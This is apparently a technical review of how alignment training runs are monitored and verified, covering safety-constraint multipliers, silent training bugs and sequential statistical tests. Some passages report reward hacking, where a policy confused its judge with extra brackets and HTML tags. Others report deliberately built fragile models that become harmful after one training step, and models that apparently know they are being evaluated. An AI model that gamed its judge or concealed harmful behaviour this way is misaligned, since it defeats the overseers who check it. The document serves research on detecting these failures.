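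Li and colleagues' method replaces the latest violation $g_t$ with $2g_t-g_{t-1}$. If the violation has just fallen from 0.10 to 0.08, the update uses 0.06, so the multiplier grows more slowly before harm falls to the limit. On a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model, their method met the safety constraint, while the standard method produced a less safe model with a lower reward. Li and colleagues chose high learning rates to make the standard method unstable. The multiplier's rate was 0.5, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 in Safe RLHF, so the test doesn't show that the standard method fails at ordinary settings.

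In their own experiments, Tessler and colleagues limited the average motor torque of six simulated robots to 25%. Three robots finished slightly above the limit, at 25.2%, 26.0% and 26.7%, and one finished far below it, at 15.2%. The multiplier's learning rate was nearly constant in these runs. It was multiplied by 0.999999999 at each step "to avoid oscillations". A rate that shrinks by a fixed factor has a finite sum, so even these experiments didn't satisfy the proof's conditions.

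### A run that ended before the multiplier settled

*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) reports the closest measured case in a language model. Han trained a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model for 80 steps with a version of GRPO, using another model's estimated probability of harm as the cost. The table shows one run for each limit, with training figures averaged over the last 15 steps.

| Limit on harm | Estimated harm in training | Multiplier | Harm on new adversarial prompts |
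|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 0 | 12.2% |
| 0.20 | 0.15 | 0 | 12.0% |
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 1.42 | 7.6% |
| 0.05 | 0.09 | 3.78 | 6.5% |

With the tightest limit, the multiplier was still rising when the run ended, and estimated harm was almost twice the limit. The multiplier settled in a longer run of 120 steps, so the first run was too short. A falling learning rate was apparently not the cause, since Han gives a single rate of 0.5 for the multiplier. A cosine schedule that lowered this rate to zero would have halved the accumulated rate from 40 to 20 and probably left the multiplier even lower at the end of the run, but Han didn't test this.

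A biased scorer can also make the multiplier settle at the wrong value. The multiplier stops moving when the scorer's average equals the limit, so if the scorer overstates harm by $b$, the true rate settles at the limit minus $b$. Han tested the opposite bias by cubing the scores used for the penalty and the limit, which keeps their order but makes them much smaller. In all three runs, the multiplier returned to zero because the logged harm met the limit of 0.10. Actual harm on new prompts was about 12%, no lower than without a constraint. This is a measured silent violation, caused by the scorer rather than the learning-rate schedule.

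GRPO can also stop a rising multiplier from affecting the policy. On a harmful prompt, the penalized reward is $1-(1+\lambda)p$, where $p$ is the scored probability of harm. Dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the factor $1+\lambda$. In Han's runs with this version, the multiplier climbed to between 3.2 and 4.7 while estimated harm stayed between 0.15 and 0.21, above the limit of 0.10.

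In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in a driving model that was supposed to stay on the drivable area in 99% of scenes. When they combined the reward and penalties before standardizing, the constraint had nearly the maximum weight, but compliance on difficult test scenes was 88.7%. Standardizing each part separately raised compliance to 92.8%. The test scenes were harder than the training scenes, so the remaining gap to 99% may not come from the multiplier.

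Han got the best results by standardizing each part separately and correcting the scorer's bias with human-readable labels from another AI judge. Harm on new prompts fell to 4.8%, compared with 8.9% for GRPO without a constraint.

### Computing the multiplier before training

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, avoid the race between the two updates by finding the multiplier first. For a fixed $\lambda$, the best policy under a KL penalty has a known formula. Substituting it into the Lagrangian gives

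$$D(\lambda)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\ln\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\exp\Big(\frac{r(x,y)+\lambda h(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)\Big],$$

where $h$ is the safety score minus the required level. This function is convex, so ordinary gradient descent finds the $\lambda\ge 0$ that minimizes it. The calculation needs only scored responses from the reference model, for example 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Developers then train the model once, with the fixed reward $r+\lambda h$.

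The policy's schedule can't affect a multiplier chosen this way, but it can still leave the policy short of the optimum that the formula assumes. The calculation also becomes unreliable if the constraint requires moving the policy more than $\ln 128$, or about 4.9 nats, from the reference on a prompt, because reweighting 128 responses can't represent a larger change.

Experiments with fixed coefficients also give reason for caution. In Han's tests, fixing the multiplier at 1.42, where the adaptive run had ended, left harm at 12.0%. Fixing it at 2, near the adaptive run's peak, reduced harm to 8.1%. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, and none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adaptive multiplier. These weights didn't come from Huang and colleagues' formula, so the results don't refute it. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also proposes replacing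 the adaptive multiplier with a fixed penalty.

### Is it enough to measure the final violation?

The conditions in the proofs are sufficient but not necessary. A multiplier that has to reach 2 can get there even if its learning rates have a finite sum, and Safe RLHF greatly reduced harm with schedules that don't meet the conditions. Other proofs cover finite runs. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective* (2024) gives a bound on the constraint violation that shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/5}$, where $T$ is the length of training, if the multiplier's step size is suited to $T$. The bound is weak in practice because making it ten times smaller takes about 100,000 times as much training.

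A team could therefore ignore the proofs and measure whether the finished model meets the limit. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), which tests AI agents on clinical tasks, takes this approach. It caps the safety multiplier at 6 to keep training stable, acknowledges that this gives no hard guarantee, and reports the resulting safety levels.

Measuring a finished model's rate of harmful responses gives better evidence that it meets the safety limit than a convergence theorem does, provided the team uses new prompts and a judge other than the scorer that set the multiplier. The test also needs enough prompts. If 45 of 1,000 responses are harmful, the measured rate of 4.5% is below a limit of 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be above 5.5%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) criticizes Safe RLHF for giving no guarantee about how likely the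 trained model is to satisfy its constraint, and proposes constraints that hold with a stated confidence.

The failure caused by a falling multiplier rate is still a prediction for language models. Han measured a run that was too short, and Li and colleagues measured instability at high rates, but neither compared schedules for the multiplier. A direct test would train the same model with a constant and a falling multiplier rate, keep the policy's schedule the same, and compare the final harm rates. A third run, with a falling rate that adds up to the same total as the constant one, would show whether the shape of the schedule matters or only the total.

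## Automatic checks for rules that must hold exactly

Some preconditions are either true or false, so a program can test them throughout a run without sampling. It can check that the frozen weights haven't changed, that copies of a weight on different processors agree, that the reference model is the intended checkpoint, and that each parameter has the right weight decay setting. A measured rate of harmful responses, by contrast, always has some statistical uncertainty.

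Many of these tests use a *hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from all the bits of a file or weight matrix. Identical inputs always give the same hash, and changing even one bit almost certainly gives a different one. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) puts the data sent for a hash check at 32 bytes, compared with 216 megabytes for the full difference between two versions of a model. A mismatch shows that something changed but not what, so finding the cause also requires a saved copy.

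### The BLOOM-176B incident

BLOOM-176B is a language model with 176 billion parameters that Hugging Face and its partners trained in 2022 on 384 processors. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes how copies of some of the model's weights, which should have stayed identical across processors, diverged during the run without anyone noticing.

The model was too large for one processor, so the training program split most of its weight matrices across several. Each processor kept a full copy of the *LayerNorm* layers, which rescale activations, because these layers are small. The copies should have received identical updates and so stayed identical. But the optimizer software had a bug in *gradient clipping*, which shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit. The software clipped the copied layers' gradient only on the first processor. With a limit of 1 and a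 gradient of length 4, the first processor would have shrunk the gradient to a quarter of its length, while the others used it unchanged.

The loss looked normal because it measured the model as it ran, with its mismatched copies. The mismatch matters when someone merges the pieces into one file to release the model or to continue training on a different arrangement of processors. The developers found it after 10 days, while investigating another error, and needed nine more days to merge the weights and limit the damage. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*, which describes the training as "surprisingly smooth", gives a pace of about 100 steps every three hours, so the copies drifted apart for about 8,000 steps in those 10 days.

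Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small language model. Merging the copies raised the test loss by 2.7% after 2,000 steps and by 4.7% after 4,000.

### How TrainCheck finds and applies rules

A rule that the LayerNorm copies must be equal would have exposed the bug almost immediately, but someone would have had to think of it. Jiang and colleagues built a program called TrainCheck that derives such rules from other training runs:

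1. Run a few example programs that seem sound and record a *trace* of each. The trace lists function calls, changes to the model and the optimizer, and context such as the step number and the processor. For each array of numbers, it stores a hash instead of the values.
2. Propose candidate rules by filling in five templates. One template requires two values to be equal, even if both change over time. Another requires one event to happen during another, for example a change in the weights during every optimizer step. The remaining templates cover the order of function calls, their inputs and their outputs.
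3. Test each candidate on the traces, and separate the cases where it holds from those where it fails.
4. Look for a condition that is true whenever the candidate holds and false whenever it fails. If there is none, discard the candidate.
5. During a new run, record only what the remaining rules need. Whenever a rule's condition is true, check the rule and report any violation.

Jiang and colleagues call the condition in step 4 a "precondition". They mean the circumstances in which a rule applies, not something that a method's guarantee depends on.

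A simplified version of the BLOOM rule shows how this works. Suppose a trace contains three pairs of weights. Two copies of a LayerNorm weight on different processors are equal. Two pieces of a split matrix on different processors are unequal, as are two different LayerNorm weights on the same processor. Only the equal pair is both unsplit and on different processors. All three pairs are in GPU memory, so TrainCheck leaves that condition out. The resulting rule is that unsplit weights must be equal across processors.

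Equality failed 38 times as often as it held because most weights are split, so a method that kept only rules that usually hold would have discarded this rule.

Jiang and colleagues derived the BLOOM rule from an official example program running on two processors with a different optimizer. When they applied the rule to the reproduced bug, TrainCheck raised an alarm at the third step, one step after clipping first took effect. A difference of 0.00000001 in a single number is enough to trigger the alarm.

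### Errors found, false alarms and overhead

Before building TrainCheck, Jiang and colleagues studied 88 silent errors from bug reports, forums and published accounts of large runs. User code and training frameworks each caused 32% of the errors, mathematical routines and hardware 12% each, and compilers 8%. The collection includes only errors with a documented cause, so it doesn't show how common silent errors are.

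They then reproduced 20 real errors, six of them from the study, and compared TrainCheck with earlier tools.

| Method | Errors detected, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| TrainCheck | 18 |
| Three detectors that watch loss, accuracy and gradient size, combined | 2 |
| Two tools that check the shapes of arrays, combined | 1 |

TrainCheck detected each of the 18 bugs within one step of it taking effect. The detectors that monitor the loss caught only cases where the model had stopped learning altogether.

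One of the two errors that TrainCheck missed was a wrong count of the total training steps, which ended training early. This kind of error matters for learning-rate schedules because many use the total to set how fast the rate falls. TrainCheck doesn't track ordinary program variables like this count, since doing so would slow training too much.

On 63 programs without known bugs, TrainCheck's false alarm rate stayed below 2% when its rules came from five or six example programs, and below 5% with two or three. When there is a real fault, users can still have to separate the relevant violations from the irrelevant ones. In one faulty run, where the optimizer held the wrong parameters, TrainCheck reported 100 violations, of which 52 pointed to the fault. Many of the others came from settings in the example program, such as a dropout rate of 0.5, and were easy to dismiss.

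Checking 100 rules typically slowed training by less than 2%, although very small models took up to 1.6 times as long per step. Deriving the rules took up to 38 hours, but a team can do this before the run. Six example programs gave about 3,000 rules, which the researchers reduced to 100 by favouring rules for parts of the software that were less tested or more likely to change.

TrainCheck would probably have missed the drift at Gnani.AI. It stores one hash for each weight matrix, and Gnani.AI's new vocabulary rows were in the same matrix as the frozen ones. Training the new rows changed the hash at every step, whether or not the frozen rows changed. TrainCheck would also have been unlikely to infer the rule, because few example programs freeze only part of a matrix. The engineers' own bit-for-bit comparison worked because they wrote it specifically for the frozen rows.

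### Tests before the run starts

Automatic checks can catch some errors before training begins. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) describes a library that runs 18 checks on a model with one batch of data, then restores the model and optimizer. Among other things, it checks that the optimizer includes every trainable parameter and that one step changes all of them but leaves frozen parameters unchanged. A full check took a median of one second.

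To test the library, Gwardys inserted silent bugs into 191 models from families not used to develop it. It detected 78% of the bugs, compared with 40% for an older set of checks and 48% for a monitor that covered 100 training steps. In an earlier test on 103 models, it caught 89% of cases where a supposedly frozen layer was still training, while the other tools caught at most 1%. The library also reported failures in 11 of the 191 unmodified models, though some of these were real defects, such as a model that ignored its attention mask.

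The library can check only what a developer has declared frozen. An early version silently ignored a declaration if a shared matrix appeared under a different name, the same problem that tied weights cause in code that freezes parameters. The library now recognizes alternative names and warns about names that match nothing.

A one-step test can miss weight decay acting on weights that should stay fixed, because one step may shrink them by less than the comparison's tolerance. If warmup starts from a learning rate of exactly zero, the first step doesn't change the weights at all. The test should therefore use the peak learning rate and check that the weights are exactly equal before and after the step.

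Tests like these cannot catch most real silent errors. Of 18 errors that the TrainCheck project published, Gwardys judged that only three could show up in a test of the model before training. The others were in the training loop, the data loading, the communication between processors or the framework.

### Loading, saving and resuming

Amazon uses its Plumbline system to check both the training loop and the steps around it. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Plumbline* that the system found 61 problems when they tested five newly released models on three training frameworks. Of these, 32 were silent, and comparisons with a trusted reference caught 29 of those first. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that had passed the tests for stable training.

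Five silent problems appeared when a run resumed from a saved checkpoint because the program had failed to restore something correctly, such as the position in the learning-rate schedule or the optimizer's step count. In one model, losing the step count changed the loss by up to 3.7%, while uninterrupted repeat runs differed by at most 0.02%. AdamW uses this count to correct its running averages for starting at zero. If the count restarts but the averages don't, the first step after resuming is about 2.2 times too large at common settings. Plumbline catches such errors by comparing the restored state with the saved state bit for bit.

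Two runs can have overlapping loss curves and still differ in their weights. *ZOCheck* (2026), which tests recovery from crashes, therefore hashes all parameters after every step and compares the hashes with those from an uninterrupted run. Argonne National Laboratory's *pretraining llms* (2026) describes a similar test, in which a 50-step run after each software update must match an earlier run exactly in loss, gradient size and peak memory. The team went through 46 updates in seven weeks, and any of them could have changed the results. However, an exact match only shows that nothing has changed, so the test would miss a bug already present in the earlier run.

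### Four rules for an alignment run

The following rules cover the exact conditions from the earlier cases:

```
after each optimizer step:
    frozen weights and buffers == saved copy, bit for bit
    hash of each copied weight is the same on every processor

at the start, after each resume and after each planned replacement:
    hash of the reference model == approved hash

at the start and after each resume:
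    every trainable parameter is in exactly one optimizer group
    its weight decay and learning rate match a written list
```

Under the first rule, comparing Gnani.AI's frozen vocabulary rows with their 2.8-gigabyte copy would take about 3 milliseconds, since an A100 processor reads about 2 terabytes per second from its memory. Checking every 100 steps would be enough to catch weight decay, because a decayed weight doesn't recover by itself. At Gnani.AI's peak learning rate and a weight-decay coefficient of 0.1, the weights would shrink by at most 0.1% between checks.

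*Buffers* are stored values that the optimizer doesn't update, such as the running averages in batch normalization. *Published Unlearning Numbers Move Per Checkpoint* (2026) shows why the comparison has to include them. Pairs of models with identical weights but different normalization buffers differed in test accuracy by 9.5 to 75.8 percentage points.

The comparison should also cover every number, not a sample. *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a robot-control model in which 96% of the numbers in the trained part were bit-identical in a before-and-after comparison. A spot check of ten numbers from that part would find no change about two times in three, so a part that is training could look frozen.

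Trainable weights can also fail to change. Wen and colleagues found a run in which 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed at a step kept their old values. The learning rate was 0.000005, and the program stored the weights in the 16-bit BF16 format, so most updates were too small to change the rounded values. The loss looked normal. Safety training in such a run would be much weaker than one would expect from the schedule, so a team should check both that trainable weights change and that frozen ones don't.

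Checking the rule about copies would have added almost no time to BLOOM's training. Its LayerNorm layers contain about 4 million numbers, or 16 megabytes at full precision. Hashing them at 1 gigabyte per second takes about 0.02 seconds, while each training step took nearly two minutes. Hashing the whole model takes longer, so a team might do that only when it saves a checkpoint. The rule doesn't apply to each processor's gradients before the program averages them, because they come from different examples and normally differ. *Silent Inconsistency in Data-Parallel Full Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes measuring how much they differ instead.

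The reference model needs a hash because a checkpoint's name can be wrong. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) reports that widely copied files of Pythia-2.8B, a public language model, had different labels but identical contents. Hashing a reference the size of BLOOM (329 gigabytes) would take about 7 seconds if each of BLOOM's 48 machines processed 1 gigabyte per second. If developers replace the reference during the run, as DeepSeek did, a log of the hashes would also show which reference each KL reading was measured against.

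A model can load incorrectly even when its file is correct. Wen and colleagues found that one framework swapped the rows and columns of a matrix in each of gpt-oss-20b's 32 expert blocks when loading the model. The matrices were square, so this raised no error. Training started at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, but the loss fell and the run passed the stability tests. If the policy and the reference both load this way, the KL divergence between them still starts at zero. A team can catch this error in seconds to minutes by comparing the loaded model's outputs on a few fixed prompts with those of the official version.

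Checking the optimizer groups takes well under a second, since even a large model has at most some thousands of named parameters. Most of the work is writing the list, which someone has to do separately from the code that builds the groups, or the check will repeat that code's mistakes. In Medeiros's PolyGLU run, a check that reused the code's rule about array shapes would have missed the error, but checking against a list of names would have caught it before the first step.

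Checks can also contain bugs. The researchers on the robot-control model found that their own script had treated a checksum setting as proof that a file was intact, and had accepted an empty file. Wen and colleagues guard against this by inserting a fault into a copy of the data wherever a check allows some tolerance. The check passes only if it catches the fault. A team could test its check for frozen weights by changing one bit in a copy of the weights.

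### A schedule that passes every check

Jiang and colleagues limit TrainCheck to violations of correctness and exclude poor values for *hyperparameters*, the settings that developers choose, such as the learning rate. A run that saves its safety examples for the end of a cosine decay to zero can pass all four rules, even though those examples barely change the model. A run with a KL coefficient that is too small, or a safety multiplier that rises too slowly, would also pass.

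Tests run before training catch some poor settings. Gwardys's library flagged a program whose learning rate was too low, and one of its checks is whether a model can quickly learn a single batch. But this check only covers the rate at the start of a run, so it can miss a schedule that starts at a normal rate and wastes safety data that comes late in the run.

A team can turn a choice of schedule into an exact rule by setting a threshold. For example, it could require that at least 5% of the learning rate, summed over all training steps, remains when the safety data first appears. A program can check this from the schedule before training begins, with almost no computation. The threshold is hard to choose, because existing experiments on safety data don't support any particular number.

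## Measuring conditions that wear away gradually

Before a run, a team can calculate the learning rate at any step. But how close the model stays to the original, how well it resists attacks and whether a probe keeps working depend on what training does to the model, so the team has to measure them repeatedly during the run. These conditions usually weaken gradually, and every measurement has some error, so the team also has to decide how much weakening to accept.

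### A procedure

1. Write the condition as a number that a program can measure. For closeness to the original model, this could be the KL divergence from that model over whole responses.
2. Derive a limit from the guarantee. If no behaviour may become more than 30 percentage points more likely, Pinsker's inequality requires a divergence of at most 0.18 nats on each prompt.
3. Choose when to measure, mainly by accumulated learning rate.
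4. Decide before the run what a breach triggers and who can stop the run.

Many reasoning runs would exceed 0.18 nats early. The team should then give up the guarantee and look for other evidence of safety. If it raises the limit to 20 nats because the run settled there, the limit no longer supports any claim about behaviour.

Some quantities are worth monitoring even though no guarantee sets a limit for them. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) describes the standard statistical approach for deployed models, which also works for training. The team records how a quantity behaves while everything is normal, then sets an alarm level that the quantity would rarely cross by chance. A lower level detects changes sooner but causes more false alarms. Xie lists recalibration, an audit, human review and switching off a feature as possible responses to an alarm.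 In a training run, the team could also pause or return to an earlier checkpoint.

The interval between checks should depend on how fast the condition can change. Suppose the limit on divergence is 0.18 nats, the alarm level is 0.15, and a short trial at the peak learning rate of 0.000001 raised the divergence by 0.06 nats in 100 steps. At that pace, the divergence takes 50 steps to rise from the alarm level to the limit. The team should therefore measure it each time the accumulated learning rate grows by 0.00005, which is every 50 steps at the peak rate and every 500 steps at a tenth of it.

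Accumulated learning rate is a poor guide to when to run checks late in training. Under cosine decay to zero, if ten checks are spaced evenly by accumulated learning rate, the first comes after 5% of the steps, the ninth after 60%, and the tenth only at the final step. Rice and colleagues' image classifiers became less robust late in training, when the learning rate was low, so a team should also set a maximum number of steps between checks. It should also measure just before and after any sudden change in the learning rate, the data or the reference model.

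The table shows how the procedure applies to the eight cases. The intervals are starting points based on the earlier evidence, and nobody appears to have tested them together.

| Condition | Quantity | Interval | Response to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy stays within a KL limit | KL divergence from the original model over full responses, on average and on the worst prompts | Every 5% of accumulated learning rate, and after a jump in response length | Strengthen the penalty or return to a checkpoint; otherwise drop the guarantee |
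| The policy stays close to the original after the reference changes | The same divergence, measured from a saved copy of the original | Before each replacement | Postpone the replacement and grade new responses |
| Safety training can still change the model | Share of groups whose safety rewards vary, with all-safe and all-unsafe groups counted separately | Every step, averaged over 100 steps | Add supervised examples for all-unsafe groups; test more prompts for all-safe ones |
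| Frozen weights stay fixed | Largest difference from a saved copy | Every 100 steps | Stop, restore the weights and correct the update |
| A fixed probe still works | Detection rate of the frozen probe and of a refitted one, at the same false alarm rate | Every 5% of accumulated learning rate, and at each checkpoint that someone will use | Refit if only the frozen probe fails; if both fail, stop relying on the probe |
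| Fine-tuning avoids safety-critical directions | Share of the weight change along newly estimated directions, and the refusal rate | At least four times per stage, at equal amounts of accumulated learning rate | Update the projection; return to a checkpoint if refusals have fallen |
| Adversarial training finds nearly the worst inputs, and the robustness carries over | Accuracy under the training attack and a stronger one, on training inputs and new ones | Every 50 batches for single-step attacks, otherwise every epoch; also after each learning-rate drop | Return to the most robust checkpoint and strengthen the search |
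| The safety multiplier can still rise far enough | Harm above the limit, times the multiplier's remaining accumulated learning rate | Every 5% of steps | Raise the multiplier's rate or extend the run while the policy can still respond |

For the multiplier, the quantity to measure is roughly how much further it can rise if harm does not get worse. If it can rise by only 0.2 but needs to rise by 1, the team knows well before the end that the run will miss its limit.

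*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) reports a case where frozen monitors kept working. The researchers used a linear probe's score to shape the reward. At step 720, in models trained with three different random seeds, the frozen probe still flagged nearly all of 278 reward-hacking responses and raised few false alarms on 275 others. But the test used the same texts before and after training, so it shows that the probe still worked on the changed models, not that it would detect hacks they developed later.

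### A rising gradient norm

The *gradient norm* is the length of the gradient, and most training programs already log it. Ackermann and colleagues found that it rose as reward hacking began. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on school maths problems, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model as judge. The judge was given the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. Without regularization, the judge's scores rose sharply while true accuracy peaked early and then fell. The policy had learned to confuse the judge with extra brackets and new HTML tags. The accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained the same way fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9% at the end.

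The gradient norm also rises when training is going well. In the same researchers' summarization runs, it jumped after each reference reset, while the reward was improving quickly. They show that the norm and reward hacking rose together in particular runs, but they don't test a rule for when to raise an alarm or count its false alarms. If the norm rises unexpectedly, it is therefore sensible to grade a sample of responses with a different judge rather than stop the run at once.

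A low norm can be misleading too, because the gradient is also small at optima that are flat but wrong. Ackermann and colleagues warn of this, although they didn't encounter such optima in their experiments. The norm is also weaker evidence in runs that use their regularizer, because training lowers it directly.

### Longer responses and a mismatch between two programs

Most reinforcement learning systems for language models use one program to generate responses quickly and another to compute gradients. Both use the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders. Computers round after each operation, so the order affects the result, and the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same response. This *training-inference mismatch* violates the basic method's assumption that the responses come from the policy being trained.

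Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, measure the mismatch over a batch of $N$ responses as

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|\log\pi(y_i\mid x_i)-\log\mu(y_i\mid x_i)\big|,$$

where $\pi$ is the policy according to the training program and $\mu$ is the policy according to the generating program. Small differences can add up. If the two programs differ by 0.001 nats on each token, always in the same direction, a 4,000-token response has a mismatch of 4 nats. If the differences have random signs, the mismatch is typically around 0.06 nats.

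They trained Qwen models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on about 13,000 maths problems. With a constant learning rate of 0.000001, the 4-billion-parameter model's validation accuracy collapsed around step 300, just as the mismatch rose. The gradient norm also rose. They attribute this rise to noise, because the useful part of the gradient should shrink as the model learns the problems. A rising norm can therefore come from this mismatch as well as from reward hacking, and to tell the two apart, a team needs to measure the mismatch and have the responses graded independently.

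Lowering the learning rate to 0.0000001 kept the mismatch small. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a standard approximation in which progress per step is proportional to the learning rate, while the damage from noise is proportional to its square. Cutting the rate to a tenth therefore cuts progress per step to a tenth and noise damage to a hundredth. A low rate throughout would slow learning unnecessarily early in the run, when training is still stable, so they looked for a signal for when to lower it.

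They measured response length, which jumped in both models from an average of about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 at around step 100. They prove that the error in the gradient is at most a constant times the square of the length, so a threefold increase in length raises this bound ninefold, though the actual error may grow much less.

Their schedule halves the learning rate at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its starting value. They recommend an interval of about 1.8 times the number of steps before the jump in length.

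| Model | Jump in length | Intervals that worked | Interval that was too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | Step 110 | 125 and 204 steps; 204 slightly better | 250 steps, which only delayed the collapse |
| 8 billion parameters | Step 90 | 100 and 160 steps; 160 best | 204 steps, after which competition maths scores fell |

The schedule kept the gradient norm stable and the mismatch small. Switching to another 16-bit number format did not prevent the collapse by itself, but adding the schedule did. Most attempts to correct the mismatch by reweighting responses only delayed the collapse, though one version prevented it.

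The factor of 1.8 is only a rough guide, because it comes from two models of one family and the researchers tested it on the same runs they derived it from. Counting steps or epochs wouldn't be a better guide. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) saw accuracy drop at steps 350 to 400 in a first version of the work, and when they later used a quarter of the data, the collapse came later than with the full dataset.

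These experiments measured maths accuracy, not safety, and the remedy could end safety training early. With an interval of 204 steps, the learning rate reaches its floor at step 816. Safety examples seen after that point have about a tenth of the influence they would have had at the original rate. A team that uses this schedule should recalculate how much learning rate remains for its safety data after each cut.

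### Why behavioural tests can't settle the matter

Testing the model's behaviour at every checkpoint is not an adequate substitute for measuring all these quantities, though it may seem simpler. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that two models can respond identically to every input and still behave very differently after one more training step.

They start with a list of forbidden input-output pairs. A model is *aligned* if it produces none of these pairs. It is *robust* to a set of training examples if it stays aligned after one gradient step on them, whatever the step size. For any forbidden pair and any set of training examples that meet some technical conditions, they construct an aligned model that produces the forbidden pair after one gradient step on those examples. Before that step, the model gives the same outputs as a robust model, so input-output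 testing cannot distinguish the two.

The proof uses two neighbouring layers with no activation function between them. For any invertible matrix $A$,

$$W_2W_1x=(W_2A)(A^{-1}W_1)x,$$

so inserting $A$ and its inverse leaves every output unchanged. It does change the gradients. Suppose the model is $f(x)=abx$, with two weights $a$ and $b$. Setting both to 1 gives the same outputs as $a=10$ and $b=0.1$. Now take one gradient step on the loss $\tfrac12(f(x)-y)^2$, with $x=1$, $y=0$ and a learning rate of 0.02. The output for $x=1$ falls from 1 to 0.96 in the first model and from 1 to −1 in the second.

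Whole matrices give enough freedom to choose what the model outputs for a particular input after the step. Bakman and colleagues also prove that the number of forbidden outputs a model can hide may grow in proportion to its number of hidden parameters.

The theorem's proof assumes a squared loss and plain gradient descent on only the last two layers. Whoever chooses $A$ must know the training examples and the step size. The model must make some error on those examples, and the update must not be orthogonal to the forbidden input. The theorem shows that a fragile model exists for each update, not that ordinary models are fragile or that one model is fragile to every update.

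To test whether real language models can behave this way, Bakman and colleagues deliberately trained fragile versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The training loss rewarded good behaviour with the current weights and bad behaviour after one simulated training step on 32 harmless examples from the Alpaca instruction dataset. They then applied a real step and tested the models on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. The table shows the share of safe responses.

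| Data for the single step | Original Llama | Fragile Llama | Original Mistral | Fragile Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No step | 97.5% | 95.4% | 85.2% | 94.8% |
| The same 32 Alpaca examples | 97.3% | 8.5% | 80.9% | 4.4% |
| Other Alpaca examples | 97.3% | 9.4% | 85.1% | 23.2% |
| Dolly, another instruction dataset | 98.7% | 22.3% | 78.8% | 8.0% |
| GSM8K, school maths problems | 97.5% | 92.3% | 78.6% | 85.3% |

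Other fragile models began giving false answers to trivia questions or revealing information they had apparently forgotten. The method worked with step sizes of 0.001 and 0.0001 but not with 0.00001.

Bakman and colleagues deliberately created this fragility and left open whether it arises in ordinary training. The original models changed little after one step, which suggests that passing a test is reasonable evidence that an ordinary model will still pass after its next few updates. The fragile language models also weren't identical to the originals before the step, so a broad enough test might have distinguished them.

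A team can partly test for fragility by copying a checkpoint, training the copy on the data planned for the next stage of training, and repeating the safety tests. The choice of data matters because a trial step on maths problems would have missed most of the fragility in both models.

Behaviour can also change quickly without any deliberate trap. *SimHack* (2026), which tries to predict when reward hacking will begin, warns that a policy that hacks little at first may discover an exploit and rapidly amplify it. Test results can also be misleading because models may be aware that they are being tested. OpenAI says this awareness has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment evaluations.

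### False alarms and rare failures

Suppose a model gives harmful responses to 1% of test prompts, and a team wants to know if the rate rises to 3%. At each check, the team samples 200 responses and raises an alarm if six or more are harmful. While the true rate stays at 1%, each check has a 1.6% chance of a false alarm, and the chance of at least one false alarm over 50 checks is 55%. If the rate does rise to 3%, a single check has only a 56% chance of detecting it.

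Larger samples reduce both missed rises and false alarms. With 1,000 responses and an alarm at 20 harmful ones, a check detects the rise about 98% of the time, and the chance of a false alarm over 50 checks falls to about 15%. Small samples can also mislead a team comparing runs. *What Broke & Why* describes an evaluation whose ranking changed when the author expanded it from 36 samples to 500.

Repeating an ordinary significance test as data comes in makes false alarms much more likely. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains that someone who keeps adding data until the p-value falls below 0.05 will typically get there eventually, even if nothing has changed. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) measured this problem when monitoring AI judges. A common method that repeats a 5% test on recent data after every observation gave a false alarm on 75% of data streams with no change.

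One remedy is to schedule the checks in advance and divide the permitted chance of a false alarm among them. With 20 planned checks, each at a 0.25% significance level, the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%. This suits training runs, where teams usually plan checkpoints. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) points out that such plans are often impractical in online experiments. In a training run, the 5% limit is no longer guaranteed if someone adds a check because a curve looks strange.

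### A test that allows any number of checks

Sequential tests let a team check its results as often as it likes. To test whether the harm rate has risen above 1%, with 3% as the rate it most wants to detect, the team starts a running product at 1. It multiplies the product by $0.03/0.01=3$ for each harmful response and by $0.97/0.99\approx0.98$ for each harmless one. It raises an alarm when the product reaches 20.

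After 100 responses, four harmful ones give a product of 11, and five give 35, which triggers the alarm. If the true rate of harmful responses is 3% from the start, the alarm triggers after 230 to 310 responses on average.

The test works because each factor averages at most 1 while the harm rate is 1% or less. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) uses Ville's inequality, under which the chance of such a product ever reaching $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. A threshold of 20 therefore limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, however long the monitoring lasts. The model can keep changing during the test, as long as the team draws prompts at random and the harm rate on each draw stays at or below 1%.

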